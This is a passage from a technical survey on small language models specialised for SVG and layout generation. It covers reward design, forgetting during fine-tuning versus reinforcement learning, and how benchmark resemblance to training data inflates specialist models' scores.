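| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Million varied pages | 249.1 | 0.388 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Both | 39.7 | 0.084 |
| Real newspapers | – | – | 0.051 |

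The first two rows use the same format style and target data, so the large difference in FID probably comes mainly from the starting model. Kang and colleagues found that GPT2-XL often wrote nonsense when sequences were long. LGGPT didn't have this problem on PubLayNet, a collection of academic papers. According to the 2026 supplement to *OmniDocLayout*, PubLayNet pages average 10.7 elements, while the newspaper pages average 73.7. GPT-2 models can process only 1,024 tokens at once, and a newspaper page can come close to that limit if the prompt lists every element and the answer repeats them.

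The extra data mainly taught the model to keep boxes apart. Adding the million pages before the newspaper stage cut overlap from 8.308 to 0.084 and improved both measures on all five tasks. The varied pages alone gave a poor FID because they lack the newspapers' style and detailed labels. The comparison with newspaper training alone is not matched for compute, because the first stage added about 800 GPU-hours and the newspaper stage took only about 16.

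Larger versions of the model did not do clearly better. The version with 3 billion parameters improved FID from 39.7 to 35.8 for layouts created from scratch, but its FID was worse on the other four tasks. Kang and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted or been trained too little. They also warn that FID is unstable on a small test set, and theirs had only about 300 newspaper pages.

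The team also tested three large models with instructions but no examples. On choosing sizes and positions for newspaper elements, the small model had an FID of 10.7, compared with 202.8 for GPT-4o (2024), 69.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and 53.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). On repairing disturbed newspaper layouts, Claude had the better FID, at 3.9 compared with the small model's 10.6, although the small model's boxes matched the originals more closely. The input to the repair task already shows roughly what the page looks like, so the small model's large lead on the first task probably depends partly on having learned how these particular newspapers arrange their pages.

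### Rewarding the geometry

LaySPA starts from Qwen2.5-7B and uses the group-relative reinforcement learning described in the previous section. The model writes a short design rationale and then the boxes. Its reward has three parts, with weights given in an earlier version of the work by Li, Petrangeli and colleagues (2025), *LLMs as Layout Designers*:

R = 0.1 × format + 0.8 × quality + 0.1 × match

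The format score is 1 if a program can read the answer and the answer contains the right elements, and between 0.1 and 0.5 otherwise. The quality score combines overlap, alignment, distribution, spacing and the placement of underlays (the coloured panels behind text). The match score is the IoU between the model's boxes and a human designer's.

Li and colleagues trained on 3,000 labelled layouts from each of two poster datasets. These are the results for one of them, CGL:

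| System | Training layouts | Overlap (lower is better) | Underlay score (higher is better) | Salient region covered (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.0474 | 0.573 | 0.162 |
| LaySPA, 7B | 3,000 | 0.0257 | 0.699 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.0365 | 0.587 | 0.159 |
| PosterLlama, 7B | 48,438 | 0.0024 | 0.992 | 0.148 |
| Human designs | – | 0.0003 | 0.993 | 0.138 |

Reinforcement learning cut overlap by 46% and moved the model ahead of GPT-4o on all three measures. The comparison is uneven because LaySPA received the important part of the picture as boxes, while GPT-4o had to find that part itself.

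Li and colleagues describe LaySPA as comparable to the best specialised layout generators, but this is true only for keeping the salient region visible. Layouts from PosterLlama, a specialist that writes them as HTML, have less than a tenth as much overlap as LaySPA's. Size can't explain the gap, since both have language models of about 7 billion parameters. PosterLlama also has an image encoder and was trained with supervision on 16 times as many layouts. LaySPA's use of only 3,000 layouts is impressive, but no version was fine-tuned on the same 3,000 without a reward, so the results don't show how much the reward added beyond what the examples alone could have taught.

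The team also tried other reward weights, and found that giving 80% of the weight to quality worked best and giving 80% to the match with human layouts worked worst. The tests measured overlap, alignment, spacing and distribution, which are all part of the quality reward, so the result is weak evidence that the posters looked better.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PosterCopilot*, provide a better breakdown of the training stages. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a dataset of 160,000 posters. Their first change deals with a weakness of next-token loss. If the correct coordinate is 200, the loss gives a prediction of 199 no more credit than a prediction of 900. The team therefore made five copies of each correct layout with small random changes to the coordinates, and trained on

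L = CE(y) + λ × [CE(y₁) + … + CE(y₅)] / 5

where CE is the next-token loss, y is the original layout, y₁ to y₅ are the altered copies, and λ sets their weight. This encourages the model to spread its probability over numbers close to the correct one.

Reinforcement learning on 20,000 complex posters follows. The reward includes terms for the size and proportions of each element, and this term for position:

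IoU − d² / c²

Here d is the distance between the centres of the model's box and the designer's box, and c is the diagonal of the smallest box that contains both. IoU is zero whenever two boxes don't touch, so only the second part can distinguish a near miss from a distant one. The final stage uses 1,000 posters and scores each rendered poster with a network trained to judge image quality.

| Training so far | Match with designer (IoU) | Stacking errors | Distorted proportions |
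|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.285 | 4.12 | 0.851 |
| Supervised training with altered copies | 0.311 | 3.38 | 0.699 |
| With geometric reward | 0.347 | 1.72 | 0.061 |
| With image-quality reward | 0.342 | 0.56 | 0.045 |

The geometric reward nearly eliminated distorted proportions, which it directly penalised. Stacking errors, where one element wrongly covers another, also halved, although the reward has no term for stacking order. The drop in stacking errors is better evidence of a general improvement, but part of it may come from elements overlapping less often, because the measure counts only overlapping pairs.

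### A large model as checker

A layout system built on small models may still depend on a large one. *PlayGround* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) fine-tunes three copies of Qwen3-VL-8B for different jobs. The first predicts a rough structure and uses it to find five similar designs for reference. The second looks at the unfinished poster and plans where to put the next group of elements, such as a headline with its underline. The third writes several candidate sets of boxes for that group.

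OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, then examines the rendered candidates and picks one. It can also send back revised instructions for another attempt, with up to three rounds per group. The same model generated the labels used to train the small models to group elements and plan their placement, so PlayGround also involves distillation.

GPT-5 scored the finished posters from 1 to 5 on six criteria. On Crello, a public collection of designs, PlayGround averaged 4.00 and the original human designs 4.24. The ablation, on a subset of Crello, shows how much each part of the system contributed:

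| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 3.96 |
| Without reference designs | 3.90 |
| With the whole plan fixed at the start | 3.89 |
| With one candidate instead of five | 3.89 |
| With a random candidate instead of the checker's choice | 3.70 |

Removing the checker lowered the score by 0.26 points, almost four times as much as any other change. Some of that drop might reflect similar preferences in the checker and the judge, since both are OpenAI models.

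Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna do the planning and placement, without layout training, reference designs or a checker. It scored 3.58 when working group by group and 3.35 when placing everything at once. The small models scored 3.70 without the checker, so they seem at least competitive with a large model from mid-2026 at placing elements. But the lead is only 0.12, the small models had reference designs, and the two tests may have used different subsets of Crello.

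### Fewer examples and more right answers

Poster datasets are far smaller than SVG datasets. *SEGA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists 9,974 layouts in PKU, 23,182 in Crello and 60,548 in CGL, and introduces a new set of 105,456. SAgoge, the SVG dataset described earlier, has about 16 million training examples. An SVG file already contains its shapes and coordinates, whereas a finished poster is often a flat image. For many posters, researchers have to mark the elements, erase them and fill in the background with software, which can leave visible traces. Document pages are easier to collect because a parsing program can draw boxes around the elements, and researchers don't have to restore a background.

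A poster can also have many good layouts, whereas copying an image as SVG has one target picture. Wei and colleagues show three versions of a poster with IoU scores of 0.87, 0.43 and 0.21 against the designer's layout, and consider all three attractive. Supervised training on the designer's layout penalises the two low-scoring versions, as does any test that measures how closely a layout matches the designer's. IoU fell slightly in PosterCopilot's last training stage, but 15 raters who compared versions of the model on 10 posters rated the final one higher for visual appeal.

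Measures that need no reference can also give flawed layouts good scores. In Kang and colleagues' tests, LACE, a layout generator that doesn't use a language model, created newspaper pages from scratch. Its pages had a better alignment score than real newspapers (0.001 compared with 0.012, where lower is better), but their overlap was almost 100 times that of the real pages. Wei and colleagues add that a poster can get a good FID even if its text covers the main subject.

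Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same system and dataset. Li and colleagues report that PosterLlama covers 0.148 of the salient region on CGL and 0.209 on PKU, while Wang and colleagues report 0.245 on CGL and 0.138 on PKU. Which dataset is harder for PosterLlama therefore depends on the paper. The two groups may have used different test images or different programs to find the salient region.

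Human judgements are more informative, but the ranking can still depend on the test. More than 40 people with design backgrounds compared PosterCopilot with six other systems, using 25 posters for each, and preferred PosterCopilot in over 74% of comparisons on average. The six systems included Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), an older layout system called LaDeCo, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is from the same family as PosterCopilot's base model but about ten times the size. When Lee and colleagues retested PosterCopilot and LaDeCo with GPT-5 as the judge, LaDeCo averaged slightly higher on Crello (3.38 against 3.26), while PosterCopilot scored slightly higher on a second dataset (3.28 against 3.21). The posters and the judge both differed from those in the original study, so either could explain why PosterCopilot's clear lead disappeared.

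## What happens to a small model's other abilities when it is specialised?

Specialised training can weaken a small model's other abilities, leave them much as they were, or improve them. Experiments since 2023 include clear cases of all three. The outcome depends heavily on the training settings and on whether the training data also includes general examples. For models that specialise in drawing, the outcome is mostly unknown because few developers have published general test scores from before and after training.

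### The trade-off as stated in 2023

In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of what a small model loses when it is specialised. They hypothesised that a large model spreads its capacity over many tasks, while a small model has little capacity but can still do well if training concentrates that capacity on one task.

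They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a family of models already trained to follow instructions, on about 130,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. A much larger OpenAI model had written the solutions. To measure the effect on other abilities, they tested the models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied, difficult tasks, and asked for either the answer alone or reasoning followed by the answer. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, in per cent.

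| Model size | School mathematics | General tasks, answer only | General tasks, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter model gained 8.9 points in mathematics but lost 36.7 points on general tasks. The largest model kept about two fifths of its answer-only score, which fits the idea that more capacity helps a model keep its old skills.

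Capacity can't be the whole explanation, though. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed would score well above 3%. Scores this low suggest that the models had stopped answering in a format the test could grade. The models also lost the ability to reason before answering as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas a model that was running out of capacity would probably lose it gradually.

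The format of the training examples also mattered. A model trained on prompts that included a few solved problems could afterwards answer both with and without such examples, but a model trained without them lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

### Newer specialists, similar losses

Later models are far better at mathematics, but many still pay a high price for specialising. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested 19 models fine-tuned for mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal, and compared each with the general model it came from. Some of the models have 32 billion parameters, so not all are small. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

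| Specialists | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| | Following instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Programming | Coding problems | 20.1 | 55.5 |
| | Following instructions | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| | Questions within a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| | Planning | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| | Recognising that a message is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

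Scores fell by an average of 33.2 points across all the general tests, or about 24 points without the two nutrition tests.

A specialised model can seem to have lost knowledge when it has only learned to give one kind of answer. One of the nutrition models replied to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Its training had taught it to answer everything with nutrients, but it could probably still recognise a greeting. A drawing model trained only on SVG might similarly answer an ordinary question with a picture.

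Some earlier research supports this reading. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which a carefully chosen prompt restored forgotten abilities, and others in which a little retraining did. Since the abilities returned so easily, they must still have been in the model's parameters.

Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping the original model. Tang and colleagues had the specialist answer first, then gave its answer to the general model, which wrote the final response. This kept 92.0% of the gains from specialising and recovered 94.2% of the general ability, but it requires running two models. The general model can be a different model from the one the specialist was trained from. Answers from a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model reduced the nutrition errors of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 17.4 to 14.1, a better result than either model achieved alone.

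### A formula for forgetting

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting During Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* measures forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on general web text. The team fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 domains, using up to 30 million tokens of domain text and replacing 0 to 5% of the training mix with general text. For each domain, this formula fitted the results:

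rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct domain tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of general text. The other letters are constants fitted to the domain. Forgetting shrinks as the model gets larger and grows with the amount of domain data, because the model takes longer to learn from more data and moves further from its starting point.

For computer code from GitHub, the closest of the 12 domains to SVG, the constants are A = 85, B = 1,512, α = 0.61, β = 0.33 and E = 0.05. Take a model of 109 million parameters and 30 million tokens of code. With no general text, the loss rises by

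85 × 30,000,000^0.33 / 109,000,000^0.61 + 0.05 ≈ 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36

With 1% general text, 1 + B × p is about 16, and the rise in loss drops to 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. The model then typically gives the correct next token of web text 10% less probability than it did before specialisation, compared with 30% less when no general text is included. In the formula, 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as having 16 times as many parameters would.

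A model with 1.27 billion parameters would forget much less. The rise would be 0.12 without replay and 0.06 with replay. The team also pretrained its larger models on more text, so size does not explain all of the difference.

Adding more replay does not remove the constant E. Pretraining ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and this reduction lowers the loss a little further. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate undoes some of that benefit, even when the data is general.

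Replay had almost no downside in these experiments. In one run, about 600,000 tokens of general text were enough, and the loss on the domain hardly changed. Replay helped most for domains unlike web text, such as formal mathematics exercises, and least for Wikipedia. SVG code is also unlike web text, so a drawing model probably has a high risk of forgetting and much to gain from replay. Including domain data in pretraining also helps, since DatologyAI's specialised models forgot less during fine-tuning than its general model.

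The formula covers only the loss on web text. A chat model could stop following instructions with little change in that loss, so its developer would need to replay conversations too. Even that may fail when the new task is very different. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to control a robot, and the model's score on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-answering data did not prevent the decline. A score near zero on yes-or-no questions again suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

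### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In 2025, several groups found that reinforcement learning did much less damage to a model's other abilities than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. As the new skill improved, scores on tests of earlier abilities stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

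The researchers explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(y | x) × log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to an answer y for a prompt x, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose two SVG files draw the same bicycle, and a model writes the first 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. A rendering reward scores them equally, so training with it leaves these probabilities unchanged and the divergence stays at zero. If a training set contains the second file nine times out of ten, supervised training pushes the probabilities towards 10% and 90%, a large change that gives a divergence of 1.36 without improving the pictures.

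Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. Supervised training pushed the network towards one arbitrary set of labels, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct answers it was already likely to give, and it forgot less. When the researchers calculated which correct labels required the smallest change and used those for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers mattered more than the algorithm.

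The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained only 34 to 58% in the digit experiment. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how the changes affect the model's behaviour than on how large they are.

Two other experiments are consistent with this. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B learned faster from supervised training on science questions than from reinforcement learning, but that supervised training disrupted more of the model's original circuits, the groups of components that together perform a task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that helpfulness and safety scores fell as fine-tuning on school mathematics moved models further from their starting point. The scores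 fell less in larger models.

Chen and colleagues found some of the widest gaps. Each cell in this table gives the gain on the target task, then the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model and target task | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
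| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

They credit on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself has just written, with reducing forgetting. When they switched off the penalty for straying from the original model, reinforcement learning still forgot little in most cases. Supervised training also forgot little when the model wrote fresh answers before each pass and trained on the correct ones. However, the link between straying from the original model and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

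In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (November 2026) argue that much of this forgetting comes from badly chosen settings. Researchers usually pick the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered its score on the new task by 1.03 points but reduced forgetting on the older ones by 9.27 points. When they repeated the general-knowledge case in the first row of the table with different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the target task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

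Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate, but found that the model couldn't reach the same target score even with more passes over the data. Batch size may explain the disagreement. Smaller batches give the model more updates per pass, so it can still learn the task in small steps.

Joshi and colleagues have shown that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. On-policy training still has a practical advantage, because in their comparison an on-policy method preserved old abilities over a wider range of settings. But the model still lost much of its old ability when they chose that method's settings only for the new task. A developer who keeps whichever version draws best, without testing other abilities, may therefore give up general ability for a negligible gain in drawing.

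Low-rank adaptation leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices. Removing the matrices restores the original model exactly, but the model's behaviour can still narrow while they are in use. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting During Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* cites evidence that low-rank adaptation usually learns the new domain less well than full fine-tuning, and leaves the method's effect on forgetting to future work.

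### What do drawing specialists lose?

For SVG and layout models, general test scores from before and after specialised training are hard to find. The main experiments in *UniSVG* and the SVGen tests by Wang and colleagues cover only drawings. SVGen's developers updated all of its parameters, so it could have lost much of its general ability, but its icon scores don't measure that. People who say such a model's general ability "stays modest" are mostly assuming it.

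The closest thing to a direct test is *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (2024). The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 143,000 general instructions, then repeated the training with extra examples that paired drawing code with descriptions. The code included SVG and computer-aided design files. In some examples the model described the code, and in others it wrote code from a description. The table gives some of the results, in per cent:

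| Test | General instructions only | With drawing code added |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.2 | 51.5 |
| Difficult mixed tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval, whole prompts) | 14.8 | 16.6 |

All 15 scores in the full set rose, by 2 points on average. This is good evidence that drawing data need not harm a small model when it's part of a general mixture. The evidence that drawing data has special benefits is weaker, because the second model also had more training examples, and the team didn't test adding the same amount of other data. The resulting model also wasn't a drawing specialist, and training on SVG alone, as many specialist recipes do, could have a very different effect.

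*InternVL3.5* (2025) also shows that a model can learn to draw without becoming worse at text. Its 1-billion-parameter version beat the related text model Qwen3-0.6B on 15 of 16 text tests. But InternVL3.5 was trained on many subjects, so the comparison doesn't show how SVG training in particular affects text ability.

There are reasons to expect some transfer between abilities. SVG is code, and *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* found that models which program well also tend to draw well. The two may share skills, such as keeping track of nested structure, or the better models may just have had better training in everything. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It trained one model both to write SVG code from a picture and to produce a picture from SVG code. Learning both tasks improved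 each, and also helped the model answer questions about a drawing from the code alone. These tasks are closely related, so the result only shows transfer between similar abilities.

### Reasoning through drawings

Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) aimed for transfer to somewhat less similar tasks in *MentalThink*, published in July. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to sketch in SVG while working on spatial questions, such as what would be on someone's left if they stood by the sofa. The model writes code for a sketch, a program renders it, and the model looks at the picture before continuing, for up to five rounds.

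Supervised training used about 200,000 examples. A quarter taught the model to copy pictures as SVG, a quarter showed worked reasoning with sketches by Google's Gemini 3, and half covered general spatial perception. Reinforcement learning followed, with 75% of the reward for the right answer, 25% for code that renders, and none for how good the sketch looked.

| Spatial test | Before | After | Training included questions from the same benchmark |
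|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 36.0 | 76.0 | Yes |
| VSIBench | 31.0 | 55.1 | Yes |
| ViewSpatial | 36.8 | 62.5 | No |
| SpatialViz | 26.8 | 38.7 | No |
| OmniSpatial | 39.2 | 43.4 | No |
| MMSI | 27.8 | 28.0 | No |

None of these tests requires a drawing as the answer, so the gains extend to tasks where drawing is only a means to an answer. The gains are uneven, though, averaging 32 points on the two benchmarks that supplied training questions and 10.5 points on the other four, with almost no gain on MMSI. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored far below MentalThink on MindCube (56.3) but far above it on MMSI (41.8).

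The best evidence that the sketches themselves help is a comparison of three ways of reasoning that used the same teacher and questions. On MindCube, reasoning in SVG scored 57.8, plain text 42.5, and lists of boxes like those in a layout 41.1. On VSIBench, the scores were 39.4, 24.5 and 17.4, in the same order. The untrained model scored 31.0 on VSIBench, so part of SVG's lead there may be because the other two methods made the model worse.

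Lin and colleagues report no tests of general language, mathematics or programming, so it is unknown whether the benefits extend beyond spatial problems. Even within spatial reasoning, training on the SVG examples alone lowered the score for estimating the size of a room from 43.2 to 31.9, although it raised the VSIBench average from 31.0 to 44.4. Adding the general spatial examples raised the room-size score to 58.4.

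## Do small models win because the test resembles their training data?

Small models win partly because the test resembles their training data. Most claims that a small SVG model beats a large one rest on tests that its own developers built from material much like its training data. On outside tests, the lead often shrinks or disappears, although some of it remains. Most of the comparisons also predate the large models of late 2026, which draw much better than earlier ones.

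### Where the test items come from

The InternSVG team built its benchmark, SArena, to match the subjects and difficulty of its training set, SAgoge. SArena's roughly 31,000 items cover the same four kinds of drawing and ten editing tasks as SAgoge. The sample request in *InternSVG* is for an SVG that satisfies an instruction, with no canvas size given. If the large models received the same wording, they had to guess the expected proportions and level of detail, which InternSVG had already learned from millions of examples.

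The *UniSVG* test has 2,850 items sampled from the same dataset as the training examples. The model copies an image in 1,000 of them, draws from a description in 500, and answers a question in 1,350. The team removed near-duplicate drawings before sampling, which makes test items less likely to duplicate training examples. Each drawing request uses one of 20 stock phrasings, and GPT-4V wrote the descriptions.

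SVGen's 1,143 test icons are a random sample of its multicoloured icons. The team had expanded that collection from about 100,000 originals to 203,205 files by adding copies with changed colours or reordered paths. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they set the test icons aside before making the copies. If they set them aside afterwards, many test icons would have a near-duplicate in the training data. They also note that general models draw icons of inconsistent size and proportions when the request gives no canvas size, which suggests that their own requests gave none.

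### How a matched test helps without copied items

FID, the measure on which the specialists do best, compares a set of drawings with a reference collection. For a single feature, it reduces to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature in the model's drawings, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those in the reference collection. Suppose the feature is the share of the canvas that an icon fills, and the reference icons average 0.8. A specialist that has learned this habit scores zero. A general model that draws equally good icons with wider margins, averaging 0.6, gets a penalty of 0.04. The real measure penalises differences in style in the same way, across many features.

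File lengths suggest that InternSVG has closely learned its collection's style. SArena's illustrations average 8,181 tokens and InternSVG's about 8,100, while Claude Sonnet 4's average about 1,000 and GPT-4o's 473. Many of the training illustrations are automatic tracings, and InternSVG seems to have learned to draw like a tracing program. It did less well on CLIP, which compares each picture with the request rather than with the collection. InternSVG scored 21.1 on illustrations, behind Claude at 23.1, GPT-4o at 23.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 24.8.

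The editing tasks contain a clearer case of a learned convention. When asked to crop a drawing, for example to its left half, InternSVG scored a PSNR of 100, a perfect match, while Claude and GPT-4o both scored 9.6. Yet Claude could clearly edit SVG code, since it scored 100 on simple colour changes and 97.5 on transparency. A likely explanation is that "crop" has two reasonable meanings. A model can keep the canvas and blank out the right half, or shrink the canvas so that the left half fills the picture. Only one of these would match the reference. InternSVG's starting model scored 10.3 before the specialised training, so it too had to learn which result counted as correct. A single worked example in the prompt might have taught the large models the same thing.

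Style transfer requests, such as replacing a man with a woman who has a bob haircut, can't be solved with a simple rule. Claude was slightly ahead on these, at 18.4 to 18.1.

In the UniSVG test, part of the specialist's lead comes from the wording of its answers. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL beat Claude 3.7 by 0.030 on the combined score. Applying the published weights to the separate results splits that lead as follows:

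| Part of the test | Weight | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Copying images | 45% | 0.014 |
| Drawing from text | 45% | 0.002 |
| Answering questions | 10% | 0.014 |

Nearly all of the last figure comes from two measures of how closely an answer's text resembles the reference answer. A model trained on answers from the same source has an advantage on those measures. On the harder questions that the team marked right or wrong, Claude led by 62.4% to 60.4%.

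Drawing from text contributes almost nothing to the specialist's lead over Claude, even though the scoring should favour the specialist. *UniSVG* compares each drawing with the icon its description came from, so a good drawing in another style loses points. Fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 also beat Claude overall, but on this part it scored 0.709 and Claude scored 0.735.

### Home and away

InternSVG's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on questions about SVG code almost vanished on SGP-Bench, the outside test. The results by type of question show where it went. Scores are in per cent:

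| Type of question | SArena: InternSVG | SArena: Claude | SGP-Bench: InternSVG | SGP-Bench: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the drawing means | 99.7 | 80.6 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Colour | 93.0 | 91.5 | 85.5 | 89.5 |
| Counting | 61.9 | 53.8 | 70.7 | 67.6 |
| Shape | 85.8 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 79.0 |

InternSVG kept its lead on shape and part of its lead on counting, which is good evidence that it learned something general about reading SVG code. Its lead on meaning went from 19 points on SArena to a small deficit. That category accounts for about 60% of its overall lead on SArena.

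InternSVG's score of 99.7% is suspicious because it gets more than a third of the counting questions wrong. It may have recognised familiar icons, or it may have learned patterns in how the answer options were written. Giving it the questions without the SVG code would test the second possibility, since it should do no better than guessing unless it relies on those patterns.

SArena is also an away test for specialists from other groups. These include OmniSVG, by Yang and colleagues, LLM4SVG, the 2024 model by Xing and colleagues, and StarVector, an earlier model that turns images into SVG:

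| Model | Icons from text, CLIP | Illustrations from text, CLIP | Icons from an image, DINO | Illustrations from an image, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternSVG, 8B | 23.9 | 21.1 | 0.949 | 0.924 |
| OmniSVG, 3B | 21.7 | 16.9 | 0.894 | 0.797 |
| LLM4SVG, 7B | 19.5 | 15.5 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| StarVector, 8B | – | – | 0.871 | 0.650 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 23.6 | 0.874 | 0.850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 0.915 | 0.901 |

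The specialist models from other teams all trail Claude in every column where they have a score, and only OmniSVG beats GPT-4o, and only at copying icons. The InternSVG team ran these models itself and may not have found their best settings, so the gaps could be somewhat overstated. StarVector did better on chemical structures, where its DINO score of 0.977 beat Claude's 0.957.

A more realistic test gives a similar result. For *VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 annotators made sketches of drawings from GitHub and wrote demanding edits, such as turning a pie chart into a bar chart. The benchmark tests whether models can produce SVG code from sketches and from text, edit it, and describe it. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 58.74 out of 100 overall. After reinforcement learning on VectorGym's training set, it scored 66.05, beating the 235-billion-parameter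 version and matching GPT-4o.

This win still came on a test that resembles the training data, because the 300 test drawings went through the same selection process as the roughly 6,500 used for training. The reward also overlaps with the test. For descriptions, Rodriguez and colleagues rewarded the model for closeness to a human description, as measured by a network called BGE-M3, and the same measure makes up a third of the description score.

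An outside test can also share sources with the training data. *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,377 test items built from 300 icons, sorted by complexity. The icons come from Iconfont, which also supplied all of SVGen's icons and some of InternSVG's, so some of the test icons may be in those models' training data.

*SVGenius* shows that difficulty strongly affects the scores of models without SVG training. GPT-4o correctly answered 82.7% of questions about the visible features of easy icons but only 42.2% for hard ones. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.0% to 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On icons of medium difficulty, however, Qwen3-8B scored 43.6% and GPT-4o 35.5%. Every score on the hard icons is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests that set has only about 45 questions, and the medium set is probably not much larger. This reversal could easily be chance,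 so small outside tests can't reliably rank models with close scores.

### Equal pictures, unequal files

Nearly all the drawing scores so far depend on the rendered picture. But people often choose SVG because they want to edit the result, and when two files look identical, one can still be much harder to edit. A designer can move a bicycle's wheel with one click if it is a single circle, but has to find and select every piece if a program has built it from 30 coloured fragments.

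Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Pixels, Different Documents*, measured this in November with a score called Pass@k. The test works as follows:

1. Take a reference drawing and choose a part and an edit, such as moving, deleting or recolouring it.
2. Make the edit in the reference file to get the target picture.
3. Give each method the original picture and have it produce an SVG copy.
4. Search the copy for objects that a user could select within k clicks, and make the same edit to them.
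5. Count a pass if the edited area closely matches the target and the rest of the picture hardly changes.

For comparison, an "oracle" program gathers the pieces of the part with no limit on clicks. The team tested 12 methods on 635 edits. These are some of the results for the 362 edits to drawings the team made itself. PSNR here compares the copy with the original picture before any edit.

| Source of the file | PSNR | Edits passed with one click | Edits passed by the oracle |
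|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | – | 84% | 96% |
| Ideogram Vector, a commercial tool | 33.8 | 6% | 33% |
| SuperSVG, a neural network | 30.0 | 1% | 20% |
| VTracer, a tracing program | 25.8 | 4% | 29% |
| StarVector, 1B | 17.0 | 0% | 1% |
| OmniSVG, 8B | 12.4 | 0% | 1% |

An accurate picture doesn't guarantee an editable file. The most direct evidence comes from a test in which the team removed the groups from the original files and converted the clips (masks that hide part of a shape) into ordinary outlines. The pictures barely changed, with a median PSNR of 46.7, but one-click passes fell from 84% to 25%.

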